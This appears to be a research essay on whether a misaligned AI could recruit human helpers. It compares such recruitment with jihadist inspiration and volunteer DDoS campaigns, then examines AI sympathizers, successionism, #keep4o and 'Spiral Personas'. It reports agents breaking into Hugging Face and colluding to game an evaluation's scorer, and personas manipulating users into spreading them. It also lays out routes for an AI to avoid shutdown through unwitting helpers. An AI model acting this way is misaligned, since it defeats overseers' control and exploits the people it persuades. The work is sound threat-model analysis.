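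There seems to be no systematic count of how often later inquiries find an organizer, but one group of cases suggests it could be often. Between January 2014 and June 2019, people who had tried and failed to travel to join jihadists abroad began 25 plots in Europe. More often than not, they had been in contact with IS, although they might look like typical inspired attackers because they never arrived. This group is unusual, though, since arranging the journey would have given many of them a reason to contact IS.

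Self-starters would remain a majority of Cottee's 100 plots unless inquiries found an organizer behind at least 29 (37%) of the 79 he attributed to them. He could have misclassified that many, but it would be a large error. A more serious limitation is that his percentages cover only plots involving migrants. IS also sent home Europeans who had fought in Syria, and a plot involving only them would not be among the 100.

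### What an organization gains and gives up

An organization that inspires attackers has to do little beyond producing propaganda. It doesn't have to find, pay or train them, and they can't reveal much about it if the police arrest them. They can also be harder to detect. The Soufan Center's *A String of ISIS-Inspired Attacks in Europe* (2026) found indirect online influence but no embedded foreign networks in recent cases, which left the authorities with less to look for.

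The organization loses control over the timing of the attacks it inspires. START InSight (2026), a Swiss research group, classifies some jihadist attacks as "emulative", meaning that an attack in the preceding days inspired them. The share was 56% in 2021 (about ten of 18 attacks), 17% in 2022 (about three of 18) and 58% in 2023 (about seven of 12), so a few cases make a large difference. If 18 attacks fell at random over a year, about 29% would still come within a week of the one before. The figures for 2021 and 2023 are well above that, which suggests that many attackers timed their attacks in response to news of earlier ones rather than to an organization's plans.

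Inspired attackers also choose their own targets, and most have little skill. The 25 plots by failed travellers led to eight attacks, which killed seven people in all. Many of those plotters had been in contact with IS, so advice from a distance may not make up for a lack of training. An untrained person can still do enormous harm, as in Nice, but IS could not have relied on that happening.

This arrangement suits an organization that benefits from almost any attack on a broad category of people. It is much less useful to a foreign intelligence service that needs a specific document, or to a misaligned AI whose sympathizers would have to guess what it wanted. Either could ask for something specific, but investigators could then find the request.

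## Online volunteer campaigns: Anonymous and the IT Army of Ukraine

In some online campaigns, the organizers name a target in a channel that anyone can join and offer a program that volunteers can run against it. Anonymous, a loose movement of internet activists, has run several such campaigns, and the IT Army of Ukraine has done so since 2022. Small groups made most of the important decisions, although people often describe such campaigns as crowds that organize themselves, which would make them an online form of leaderless resistance.

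The volunteers usually used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send a website so much traffic that ordinary visitors cannot use it. Taking part requires no access to secrets and, with a ready-made program, almost no skill.

| | Scientology, 2008 | Operation Payback, 2010 | IT Army, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | An online video | Online posts and posters | Posts by a government minister |
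| Shared channel | Message boards and chat rooms | Chat rooms | A Telegram channel |
| Who chose targets | The dispute supplied the target; local groups planned protests | A few chat-room operators | Administrators, with some suggestions from subscribers |
| What unskilled people did | Protested, or ran a program | Ran a program | Ran a program, or lent computing accounts |
| Small core | Made videos and press releases | Ran the chat rooms and supplied most of the traffic | Managed the crowd and carried out complex intrusions |

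### Anonymous

Anonymous grew out of message boards such as 4chan, where people posted anonymously and organized pranks. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman spent years following the group for her book *Hacker, Hoaxer, Whistleblower, Spy*. In *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a study for ETH Zürich, Soesanto (2022) quotes her description of how it changed "from trolling misfits to the misfits of activism".

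The change began in January 2008, when the Church of Scientology tried to get a leaked video of Tom Cruise removed from the internet. People on the message boards responded with prank calls and attacks on the church's websites. They then announced a campaign against the church in a video, and on 10 February thousands of people, many in masks, protested outside Scientology buildings around the world.

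A small group had made the video in a separate chat room. It also wrote press releases and suggested themes for later protests, and when other participants found out, they accused it of acting as leaders. But the group could not make anyone attend, and once people knew the place and date, those in each city could organize their own protest. This campaign therefore came closest to organizing itself.

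Operation Payback was more centralized. It began in September 2010 with attacks on organizations that fought online file sharing. In December it turned to PayPal, Visa and Mastercard, which had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. Volunteers ran a program on their own computers, with a setting that let the organizers choose the target and start time. A few chat-room operators made these choices in a private channel.

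According to later accounts, the thousands of volunteers did much less to disrupt PayPal than one or two people who controlled large networks of hijacked computers. The volunteers made the attack look like a mass protest, which may have helped the campaign more than their traffic did. They also took much of the legal risk, because the program they ran did not hide their identities. In July 2011 the FBI arrested 14 people over the attacks on PayPal.

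LulzSec was a group of about six people, most of whom had met through Anonymous. It had a large audience but gave its followers little to do. In the spring of 2011 its members broke into the computer systems of companies and government bodies and published what they found. On 7 June the FBI confronted one of them, Hector Monsegur, known online as Sabu, at his home in New York. He agreed almost at once to become an informant, and kept his online identity while he helped investigators pursue his partners. In March 2012 the US authorities announced charges against six people, including Monsegur and Jeremy Hammond, who had worked with him on later break-ins. Hammond was sentenced to ten years in prison, and Monsegur to the seven months he had already served.

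An informer among Operation Payback's volunteers could have told the FBI little beyond what was already public. Monsegur, who informed on his fellow hackers, knew their plans and had talked to them for months, because people who break into a system together have to share what they learn. The skilled core was therefore the part of the movement most exposed to informers, the danger Louis Beam had wanted to avoid.

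Anonymous survived as a name anyone could use. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several of the better-known Anonymous accounts announced an operation against Russia, and each group that took part chose its own targets. Soesanto notes that three groups took files from the same Russian gas company at about the same time, apparently by coincidence. In April one person threatened in the movement's name to make satellites fall out of orbit. Others ridiculed him until he apologized, but nobody could have stopped him from making the threat.

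### The minister's call

The idea for the IT Army came from Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur. Within two days of the invasion, he suggested a volunteer cyber force to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation. On the morning of 26 February, Fedorov announced the force in Ukrainian on Facebook and Telegram, asking for developers, designers, copywriters and marketers, and promising "tasks for everyone". He repeated the call in English on Twitter that evening. All three posts misspelled the address of the Telegram channel.

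By the time the English post appeared, administrators had already published the first task, attacking 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites, in the correct channel. They had chosen these targets when there were still few volunteers to consult.

At first the organizers recommended no particular program. Volunteers downloaded whatever they found, and some clicked on malicious links in the IT Army's own chat. The organizers then published instructions and a list of approved programs, and opened a website in April. One group of supporters made participation even easier with a browser game that sent traffic to Russian sites while people solved a number puzzle. The group claimed 123,000 players by 3 March.

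Volunteers outside Ukraine could be breaking the law in their own countries by taking part, and people under Russian control risked more. In April 2022, Russia's security service detained a system administrator in occupied Crimea for running attacks from his work computer. He faced five years in prison.

### Who chose the targets

An official at Fedorov's ministry said in March 2022 that the channel's curators set all the tasks. But subscribers had some influence over targets. In early April one of them suggested three times that the IT Army attack the system Russia uses to certify and tax alcohol. The administrators adopted the idea on 2 May and thanked a subscriber for it. Volunteers and independent Telegram groups also discussed and attacked QIWI, a Russian payment company, for a month before the official channel named it as a target.

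The organizers gradually reduced this freedom. On 5 April 2022 they asked volunteers not to attack other targets on their own, because an attack worked best if everyone struck together. In early October they stopped publishing targets. *Ukraine’s Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace* (Soesanto, 2023) reports that Russian companies and security firms had been using the lists to prepare their defences.

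From then on, the volunteers' programs fetched their targets from a central list. Volunteers learned what they had attacked only from reports the administrators posted afterwards, if they learned it at all. Some also opened cloud-computing accounts and gave the IT Army the login details so its staff could run the attacks themselves. These people had volunteered knowingly, but they were close to being unwitting helpers in any particular attack.

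The crowd now mainly supplied computing power and internet connections. An organizer that already had plenty of both, as a large group of AI agents might, would gain little from the crowd.

### What the crowd and the core achieved

The results of the attack on the alcohol system are among the better documented. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that a large-scale failure of the system had prevented producers and distributors from shipping over the May holidays. The organizers tried to attack services when people most needed them. For example, they attacked university websites during enrolment and tax services at the end of the filing season.

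Most of the other evidence comes from Ukraine. The ministry said the IT Army had attacked about 2,240 targets in its first year, but that figure does not show how many sites became unavailable or for how long. The IT Army says it aims to wear down Russia's economy and public, not to affect the fighting directly. A fair test would therefore measure lost business and public frustration, but nobody seems to have measured these systematically.

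A separate in-house team carried out the more complicated operations, and the organizers did not discuss them with the crowd beforehand. In May 2022 the team attacked RuTube, a Russian video service, which stayed offline for almost three days. It later disrupted Gazprombank's website, call centre and text-message provider at the same time.

Soesanto thought in 2022 that the team probably consisted largely of people from Ukraine's military and intelligence services. He argued partly that those services were unlikely to have left offensive operations to a civilian ministry in wartime, which is plausible but indirect evidence. Better evidence came that September, when a former Dutch special forces soldier who had joined the IT Army told the newspaper De Volkskrant that 25 to 30 "generals" from the Ukrainian secret service and government ran the organization and personally selected the people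 below them.

One administrator gave a different impression, telling International Business Times that he and his colleagues had been students, teachers, designers and programmers, with no experience of DDoS attacks. Both accounts could be true, because managing a public channel requires less expertise than breaking into a bank. Ukraine also had a reason to emphasize the amateurs, who made the campaign look like a popular movement.

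### How easily outsiders got in

Anyone could join the crowd without registering, including Russians who wanted to read the target list. The in-house team screened applicants with a questionnaire about their skills, any past military or intelligence service, and whether they could spare ten hours a week. Those who passed received technical tasks that also tested their loyalty. In March 2023 more than 200 people applied in two weeks, but it is not known how many the team accepted. Some may have received task after task without learning what campaign they were working on.

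The IT Army may have lost useful help through caution, like an intelligence service that turns away a walk-in. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, an established opposition group, had disrupted their country's railway computers a month before the invasion. They emailed an offer of intelligence, tools and operations, but said on 18 March that they had received no reply, and they had not made contact by the end of April.

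The IT Army was less careful about a commercial partner. In May 2022 its website advertised a company that sold DDoS attacks, and at the end of that month US authorities seized the company's web address as part of a criminal investigation.

Outsiders could also claim to speak for the IT Army. A Twitter account with about 45,600 followers said it represented the group, and many Anonymous accounts treated it as official. Soesanto found that the account dated from 2018, had changed its name and had deleted its old posts. He thinks somebody in Anonymous probably ran it to suggest that the Ukrainian government endorsed the movement. Such an account could also have sent volunteers to the wrong target or given them a harmful program.

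### How long people stayed

The best measurements of participation come from Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*. They studied the first half of 2022, including almost two months before the invasion for comparison. They gathered reports of defacements from five archives where people report websites they have broken into and altered. After removing duplicates and reports they could not verify, they had 274,963 defacements. They also detected 1.7 million DDoS attacks with a worldwide network of decoy computers, collected 441 announcements from the IT Army's channel with almost 58,000 replies, and interviewed two people who had defaced Russian or Ukrainian sites.

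Russian sites made up 14.5% of website defacements worldwide on the day of the invasion, up from 0.6% the day before. But that was only 209 sites, and one person defaced 178 of them in a single wave. The rise lasted about two weeks. DDoS attacks on Russia increased about a week after the invasion and stayed high for roughly a month. One interviewee said they "join fast and leave fast".

The IT Army had little to do with the defacements. Only 59 of the 3,845 web and network addresses it promoted matched a defaced site, and none matched on the day it promoted them. Its influence on DDoS attacks was probably greater. Of the 2,291 network addresses it promoted, 707 (31%) appeared among the victims at some point. Few appeared on the day they were promoted, though, and many prominent Russian sites would have attracted attacks anyway.

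| Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the IT Army's channel | 307,165 on 26 March 2022 | 259,225 on 10 June 2022; 172,810 in July 2023 |
| Reactions to posts with instructions | 2,600 emojis and 421 replies on 9 March 2022 | About a quarter as much engagement from mid-May to late June |
| Defacements of Russian sites | 209 on 24 February 2022 | Back to normal after about two weeks |
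| Weaknesses in Russian systems reported to a company's programme for Ukraine | 422, from 32 people, by 14 March 2022 | None by 25 May |

The subscriber figures come from Soesanto, as do the figures for the programme that a security company linked to the IT Army set up for skilled volunteers. The defacement figures and the reactions come from Vu and colleagues.

The number of subscribers fell much more slowly than the other measures. The channel lost about 7% of its subscribers a month until June 2022, and about 3% a month over the following year. Staying subscribed takes no effort, and many subscribers had never attacked anything, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the people who remained were more committed. Soesanto himself joined hundreds of Telegram channels and chats for his research. The makers of one attack program claimed over 100,000 downloads but only 3,000 to 6,000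 people running it at any time.

Reactions to posts are better evidence of interest. Volunteers responded less in May and June, even though the administrators promoted more targets than before. However, some programs already fetched targets automatically, so a volunteer could leave one running and stop reading the channel. The researchers would have counted this as a loss of interest.

The attack data have a similar gap, because the decoy computers detect only one kind of DDoS attack and miss traffic that volunteers' computers send directly to a website. The people who defaced websites were also a different group from the IT Army's volunteers, and neither of the two defacers interviewed had been active in the IT Army's channel. The study therefore shows convincingly that casual hackers lost interest within weeks, and gives good reason to think that many IT Army volunteers did too. However,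 it does not show that the IT Army's attacks declined at the same rate.

The organizers kept the campaign going by relying less on volunteers' enthusiasm. They automated the attacks. They also published a weekly ranking of the 15 volunteers who generated the most traffic, probably in part to stop people from leaving. In June 2023 the ministry claimed that DDoS attacks on Russian sites had grown by 58% in the first half of that year compared with 2022, and credited the IT Army. If the claim is roughly right, attacks increased while the number of volunteers fell, which is possible if a few heavy users and cloud accounts supplied most of the traffic.

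Evidence about later years is thinner. CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* notes that documented attacks by the group have decreased since 2022, as other Ukrainian hacking groups formed independently of it. The decrease may partly reflect secrecy, since the organizers had become more selective about which attacks they announced. In a later article in the journal *Survival*, Soesanto wrote that the IT Army could still recruit, and thought it could develop into an advanced persistent threat, meaning a skilled group that can keep up long campaigns. Vilni Media's *Ukraine's cyber army issues a digital call to arms for the diaspora* (2025) reports a new appeal to Ukrainians abroad, which suggests that after three years the IT Army still needed volunteers, either to expand or to replace those who had left.

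## Who might volunteer to help a misaligned AI

People have already campaigned to save an AI system, found a lawyer for one and given money to another. Some were worried about the system's welfare or attached to it, while others were curious or hoped to profit. A few writers argue on principle that AI should eventually replace humanity. A misaligned AI might find volunteers among people with any of these motives.

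How useful volunteers would be to a misaligned AI depends on how far they would go. Some people may hold an opinion, such as that a sentient AI should have legal rights, and never act on it. Others may support an AI lawfully, by signing a petition or publishing what a chatbot writes. Knowingly helping an AI act against people is a much larger step, and almost all the evidence concerns opinions and lawful support.

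### Ideological sympathy

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer who tested LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not released. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he transcribed nine conversations with it in 2022 and argued to Google that it was sentient. In one transcript, the chatbot claims to be a person, discusses its rights and expresses a fear of being turned off. Lemoine also spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical treatment of LaMDA.

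Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022. It said his claims of a sentient chatbot were baseless, and that he had leaked confidential information and tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot (Kahn (2022), *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). Google later fired him (Prater (2022), *Google's AI chatbot*). Kahn found that AI researchers were nearly unanimous that Lemoine was wrong.

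Lemoine disputed one detail, saying that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). That would make him less of a volunteer, since the chatbot made the first request. But a language model tends to continue a conversation in the direction its user has taken it, and a request for a lawyer follows naturally from a conversation about rights, so the request does not show that LaMDA had a plan.

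Lemoine was an insider who broke his employer's rules for an AI's sake, but he did it openly, appealing to his managers, a lawyer, a politician and the press. None of these accounts suggests that he tried to copy the model or interfere with Google's control of it. He also had no reason to think LaMDA was acting against anyone, and he saw it as the victim.

Many people sympathize with AI in principle. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed representative samples of US adults since 2021 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Both questions were about sentient AI, so respondents could agree without believing that any existing system is sentient.

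The same people are often afraid of AI. The institute's summary, *Public opinion on AI safety*, reports that moral concern for AIs and expectations of harm from them both rose between 2021 and 2023, and that respondents strongly supported regulating AI and slowing it down. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Since 71% wanted sentient AI to be treated with respect, at least 40% of adults, give or take sampling error, must have wanted both.

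These figures are three years old, and many more people have since become used to talking to chatbots. The institute repeated the survey in 2025, but its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no newer figure for legal rights.

Some people who sympathize with AI also object to the methods meant to keep it under control. In a discussion of *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on chatbot personas, one commenter opposes research on corrigibility, which aims to make AI systems accept correction and shutdown. The commenter thinks OpenAI would use the research to make its systems "more slavelike", and would prefer research on making AI good. Such disagreements about research priorities are common among people who work on AI safety, but this opinion could matter more if someone responsible for an AI system's controls held it.

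### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its defenders reach this conclusion in different ways.

The roboticist Hans Moravec regards intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), he calls them "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Parents usually hope their children will surpass and outlive them, and it does not matter to Moravec that these children would be machines. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), a critical essay, connects his vision with an older hope of escaping the body and death.

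Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also compares AI to children, but he mainly argues that succession is inevitable. In his view, no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on its behalf to stop. He expects that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and then build systems more intelligent than people, and that over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people should prepare for this and not fear it.

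Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur, wants AI to become what he calls a "worthy successor" to humanity. He thinks that future minds could be as far above humans as humans are above rodents, and that it would be a poor ending for life on Earth if nothing ever surpassed us. But he thinks a worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new capacities, and he warns that a careless race to build AI could produce something with neither quality.

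The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most explicit moral case for replacing humanity in his article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the principle that if we can make the world much better for future generations at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong reason to do so. One day we may be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose and much better lives than ours. If so, Shiller argues, we should bring about our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them. The sacrifice would be small only if people could die out gradually, without anyone being killed.

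The comparison between AIs and children is weak because human children inherit much of their parents' nature and grow up in their society, while an AI will resemble us only as far as its developers manage to make it. Even if Sutton's argument is sound, it shows only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. People can still delay many inevitable bad things or influence how they happen.

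Shiller's argument requires us to know that the artificial beings would be conscious and would live well, and nobody has a reliable test for either. A critic can also reject his way of comparing futures, and hold that value is always value to someone and that the people who exist now have no duty to make way for others merely because those others would be happier.

Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. It would also be irreversible and might destroy things whose value we do not yet understand. He does not rule out that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI. But he says successionists often argue only that some form of succession might someday be good, then act as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get is good.

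#### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit is mostly interested in why people find successionism attractive, whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI usually know the argument that it could escape human control, and they build it anyway. This is uncomfortable, because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and extinction is frightening. Successionism relieves all these feelings at once, because builders who believe it can see themselves as heroes, with history on their side and a good future ahead.

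If Kulveit is right, successionism should be most common among people who work on advanced AI or are close to those who do. These people would also have the most to offer a misaligned AI. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among them, but he offers no measurements. He also says that other justifications are more common, such as the idea that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

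His explanation is also limited because emotional comfort can explain almost any belief, including his own, since people who warn against AI can see themselves as heroes too. Some of his examples are doubtful. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is hard to read as support for replacing people.

No representative survey seems to have measured how many people are successionists. The evidence is mostly anecdotes about a few influential people, such as the story that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

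### Attachment

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users were furious or grief-stricken. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression and had felt human. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back.

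On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some paying customers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth, but that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI (2026)). That figure may understate the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it (Small (2026)), and others tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)).

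*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined the campaign's posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, all in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Who coded the posts | Two researchers | GPT-4o mini, with preliminary checks |
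| Emotional attachment | About 27% of posts | 37% of posts that gave a reason for keeping the model |
| Practical reliance | About 13% of posts | 11% of posts that gave a reason |

The percentages have different bases. Only 22,879 of the posts in Wu's collection gave a reason, so attachment appears in about 14% of the whole collection, roughly half of Lai's share. The early protest may have been more emotional, or the two methods may have counted different things. In both studies, a small number of people wrote a lot. The accounts in Wu's collection posted about ten times each on average.

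Most of the demands were addressed to OpenAI. Of the 27,560 posts that contained a specific demand, 46% were calls for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% were for access to GPT-4o, and 12% were broader claims about rights and welfare. Wu's category for those broader claims covers humans and users as well as AI, so it is unclear how many people wanted rights for GPT-4o itself. All of these demands are lawful, and many are ones any dissatisfied customer might make.

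Lai found that about half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Those 31 posts were no more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai suggests that the forced change turned private grievances into a collective protest. The sample is small, and a person who complains of losing a choice is already close to talking about rights. Still, the retirement seems to have worked like the triggers that move some insiders to act, and posting peaked around the final date in February.

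#### Defending a model its developer has criticized

The campaign is the closest example so far of public support for an AI that its own developer considered badly aligned. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. In November an OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. By the time OpenAI retired the model, several lawsuits over deaths had named it.

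None of this persuaded the campaigners. In a press release, the #keep4o community rejected the description of GPT-4o as emotionally dangerous and called talk of "unhealthy attachment" a harmful stigma. So a developer's warning may not be enough to make users abandon a model. But because the campaigners did not accept that GPT-4o was dangerous, their behaviour does not show that they would have defended a model they believed was harming people.

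*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on an online forum, claims that some users sent OpenAI employees death threats containing the model's own words. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, a few people went well beyond lawful support.

Some observers see users' attachment to a model as a safety problem in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model planning it, because users who feel understood will want to keep the model, and a company that trains its models to please users will tend to produce that feeling.

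The paper also tested the campaigners' claim that newer models had less empathy. Across 2,100 responses to difficult emotional conversations, it found no statistically significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two smaller, later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. It did not test GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o, so whether GPT-5 felt colder remains an open question.

How attached users can help a chatbot depends partly on what they think it is. One user in Lai's study had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For someone who believes this, copying old conversations into another chatbot would not save Rui. Only OpenAI had the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so these users could only pressure the company or ask it to release the weights. In Wu's data, 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a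 category that included releasing the weights. Users who think of their companion as a personality that can be written down have more options, because they can move it to another model themselves.

#### People who post for chatbot personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes many people doing this. Adele Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The pattern was rare before 2025 and became much more common that April. Many of the personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez calls them "Spiral Personas".

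The users posted the personas' manifestos, often in so many forums that moderators removed them. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models. The users also shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and files meant to let a particular persona continue on another model. Some campaigned for AI rights. A few personas, with their users' help, wrote plans for replacing the present civilization, which Lopez found "very silly" and unrealistic. Gradually, the chatbot came to write almost everything on some users' accounts.

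Lopez thinks most of these personas behaved like parasites, because they fed their users' false beliefs and got the users to spread them. The personas need not have intended this, just as a biological parasite does not plan what it does. One commenter replied that the users might be better described as misguided altruists. Someone who believes a conscious being is in distress has an ordinary reason to post strange messages for it, so a theory of why the messages spread has to include what people believe about them. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity were involved, but thought many users also enjoyed the sense of importance their chatbots gave them.

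Some users might copy a misaligned AI's messages out of altruism, and others because they valued feeling chosen. The difference would matter less to the AI than to the users, since it would get unpaid help either way. But altruists might stop if they learned that the AI was hurting someone, while the others might be slower to believe it.

The report is weak evidence about how common such people are. Lopez did not take a random sample, count the cases or systematically interview the users. A search of Reddit also favors people who post constantly, and will miss anyone who talks to a persona privately or loses interest after a week. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* notes that the account is mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

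Lopez also shows how a cautious observer may end up helping. The report considers the possibility that some personas are making a first, clumsy attempt at a takeover. Yet Lopez has archived the files that define them, partly as a gesture of goodwill, and hopes to run some of them in a community if funding allows. Lopez reasons that people started roughly 15.8 billion GPT-4o conversations between April and August 2025, so even a 0.01% chance that each involved a person would be morally equivalent to 1.58 million people. This calculation treats every conversation as a separate possible person and relies on a probability nobody knows how to estimate. But someone who took such reasoning seriously could feel obliged to do a great deal for an AI.

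### Gain and amusement

In 2024 Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had trained it on material that included conversations between AI models. The chatbot wrote obscene jokes, announced a mock religion and asked for money. Andreessen seems to have been amused and curious, and he attached no conditions to the gift.

That October somebody created a cryptocurrency based on one of the chatbot's jokes. Truth Terminal promoted it, people sent some of it to the chatbot's wallet, and the coin's market value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most buyers presumably hoped to make money. They could profit if the chatbot attracted more attention, even if they didn't like it or had no view about AI rights.

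People who support a misaligned AI for profit or for fun are unlikely to be loyal. They will leave when their investment loses value or when they get bored. But the AI could still use any money they donated to pay people who have no sympathy for it.

People have also helped an openly hostile program for entertainment. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose instructions included destroying humanity, and published videos of its progress. It searched the web for information on nuclear weapons and wrote threatening posts. ChaosGPT was doing what its user had told it to, so it was not misaligned in the usual sense. The user also probably knew it was too weak to hurt anyone, and might have behaved very differently with a capable system.

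A more calculating person might help an AI because they expect it to become powerful and want to be on its side. Kulveit lists the wish to be on the winning side among the pressures towards successionism. No one is known to have helped an AI for this reason, and it would be a bad deal for the helper, who would have to act first and could do nothing if the AI later broke its promise.

### Whether sympathizers would help a hostile system

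Concern for AI welfare does not imply a willingness to harm people. Someone who thinks it is wrong to mistreat a possibly conscious machine will usually think it is wrong to mistreat humans, whose consciousness is not in doubt. This description fits Lemoine, most #keep4o campaigners, and the people who wanted both respect for sentient AI and a ban on creating it. Counting them as potential collaborators would be unfair and would make the estimate far too high.

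A small minority could still be different. Most people who care about animals and forests have never burned a building, but a few supporters of the Earth Liberation Front have. Ordinary opinion surveys cannot find a minority that small. Even if all 3,500 people in the AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023 had truthfully said they would never help an AI that was acting against people, this would rule out only rates above about one in 1,200, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The number of American adults willing to help could still be anywhere from zero to a little over 200,000.

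Many successionists have a further reason to refuse, because they want a particular kind of successor and a misaligned AI might be nothing like it. One participant in the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, for example, rejects handing the future to whatever maximizes intelligence or some other quantity, but defends replacing every human with copies of one specific model, Claude 3 Opus. That participant would have no reason to help a different AI that wanted to fill the world with something worthless. Faggella and Shiller would have the same objection, because their arguments depend on the successor having a valuable life. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable gives less reason to be selective, although believing succession will happen is not a reason to help bring it about.

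These objections are strong when the helper knows what the AI is doing. Someone who does not know could give a misaligned AI useful support without agreeing to hurt anyone. An AI trying to avoid being shut down by its developer could benefit from petitioners, a lawyer or a sympathetic employee, who might all think they were protecting an innocent being. A successionist could mistake an unworthy successor for a worthy one, especially if the AI described itself persuasively. Kulveit points out that some GPT-4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and argue for their rights, and that skill at persuasion is not evidence of moral insight. Like Jonathan Toebbe with his supposed foreign buyer, a chatbot's supporters may have little to judge it by except what it tells them.

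## Whether a misaligned AI would need to recruit people

A misaligned AI would have little reason to look for sympathizers if it could do the same things without them. It could work alone or with other AI agents, hire people who do not know what they are helping with, accept volunteers, or cultivate particular people as a case officer does.

| Route | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
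| Acting alone or with other agents | Computing power, network access and a task that is possible online | Hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems together |
| Hiring unwitting people | Money, a task that looks harmless and a way to check the work | Marketplaces exist, but few of their jobs seem to get done |
| Accepting volunteers | Public attention, and people willing to act | People have given AI systems money and lawful support |
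| Cultivating people | A way to reach the person, and enough influence to change what he does | AI beat expert persuaders in experiments; an attempt on a software maintainer failed |

### Acting without people

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. According to the summary in Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

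The agents found hundreds of helpers without recruiting any people, but they were not trying to escape or to hurt anyone. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes the investigators, who thought the agents attacked mainly to understand the program that scored the test. The investigators also thought the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

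The case shows that agents can cooperate on a difficult task online. It provides little evidence about tasks that require a body, a legal signature or somebody else's permission, which are the tasks an AI would most need people for.

### Hiring people who do not know

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Early offers included $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers.

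Independent counts suggest much less real use. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, with places for 12,049 workers. Only 295 of those places (2.4%) had been filled. (Mehta and Deshkumar call the 295 listings at one point, but their breakdown makes sense only for places.) Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker. One of the two researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter also earned nothing in two days of trying (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

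By 31 May the market had more listings but did not look much healthier. YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, and 531 of them had already been cancelled. All but one of the 981 came from RentAHuman, because its two rivals were almost empty.

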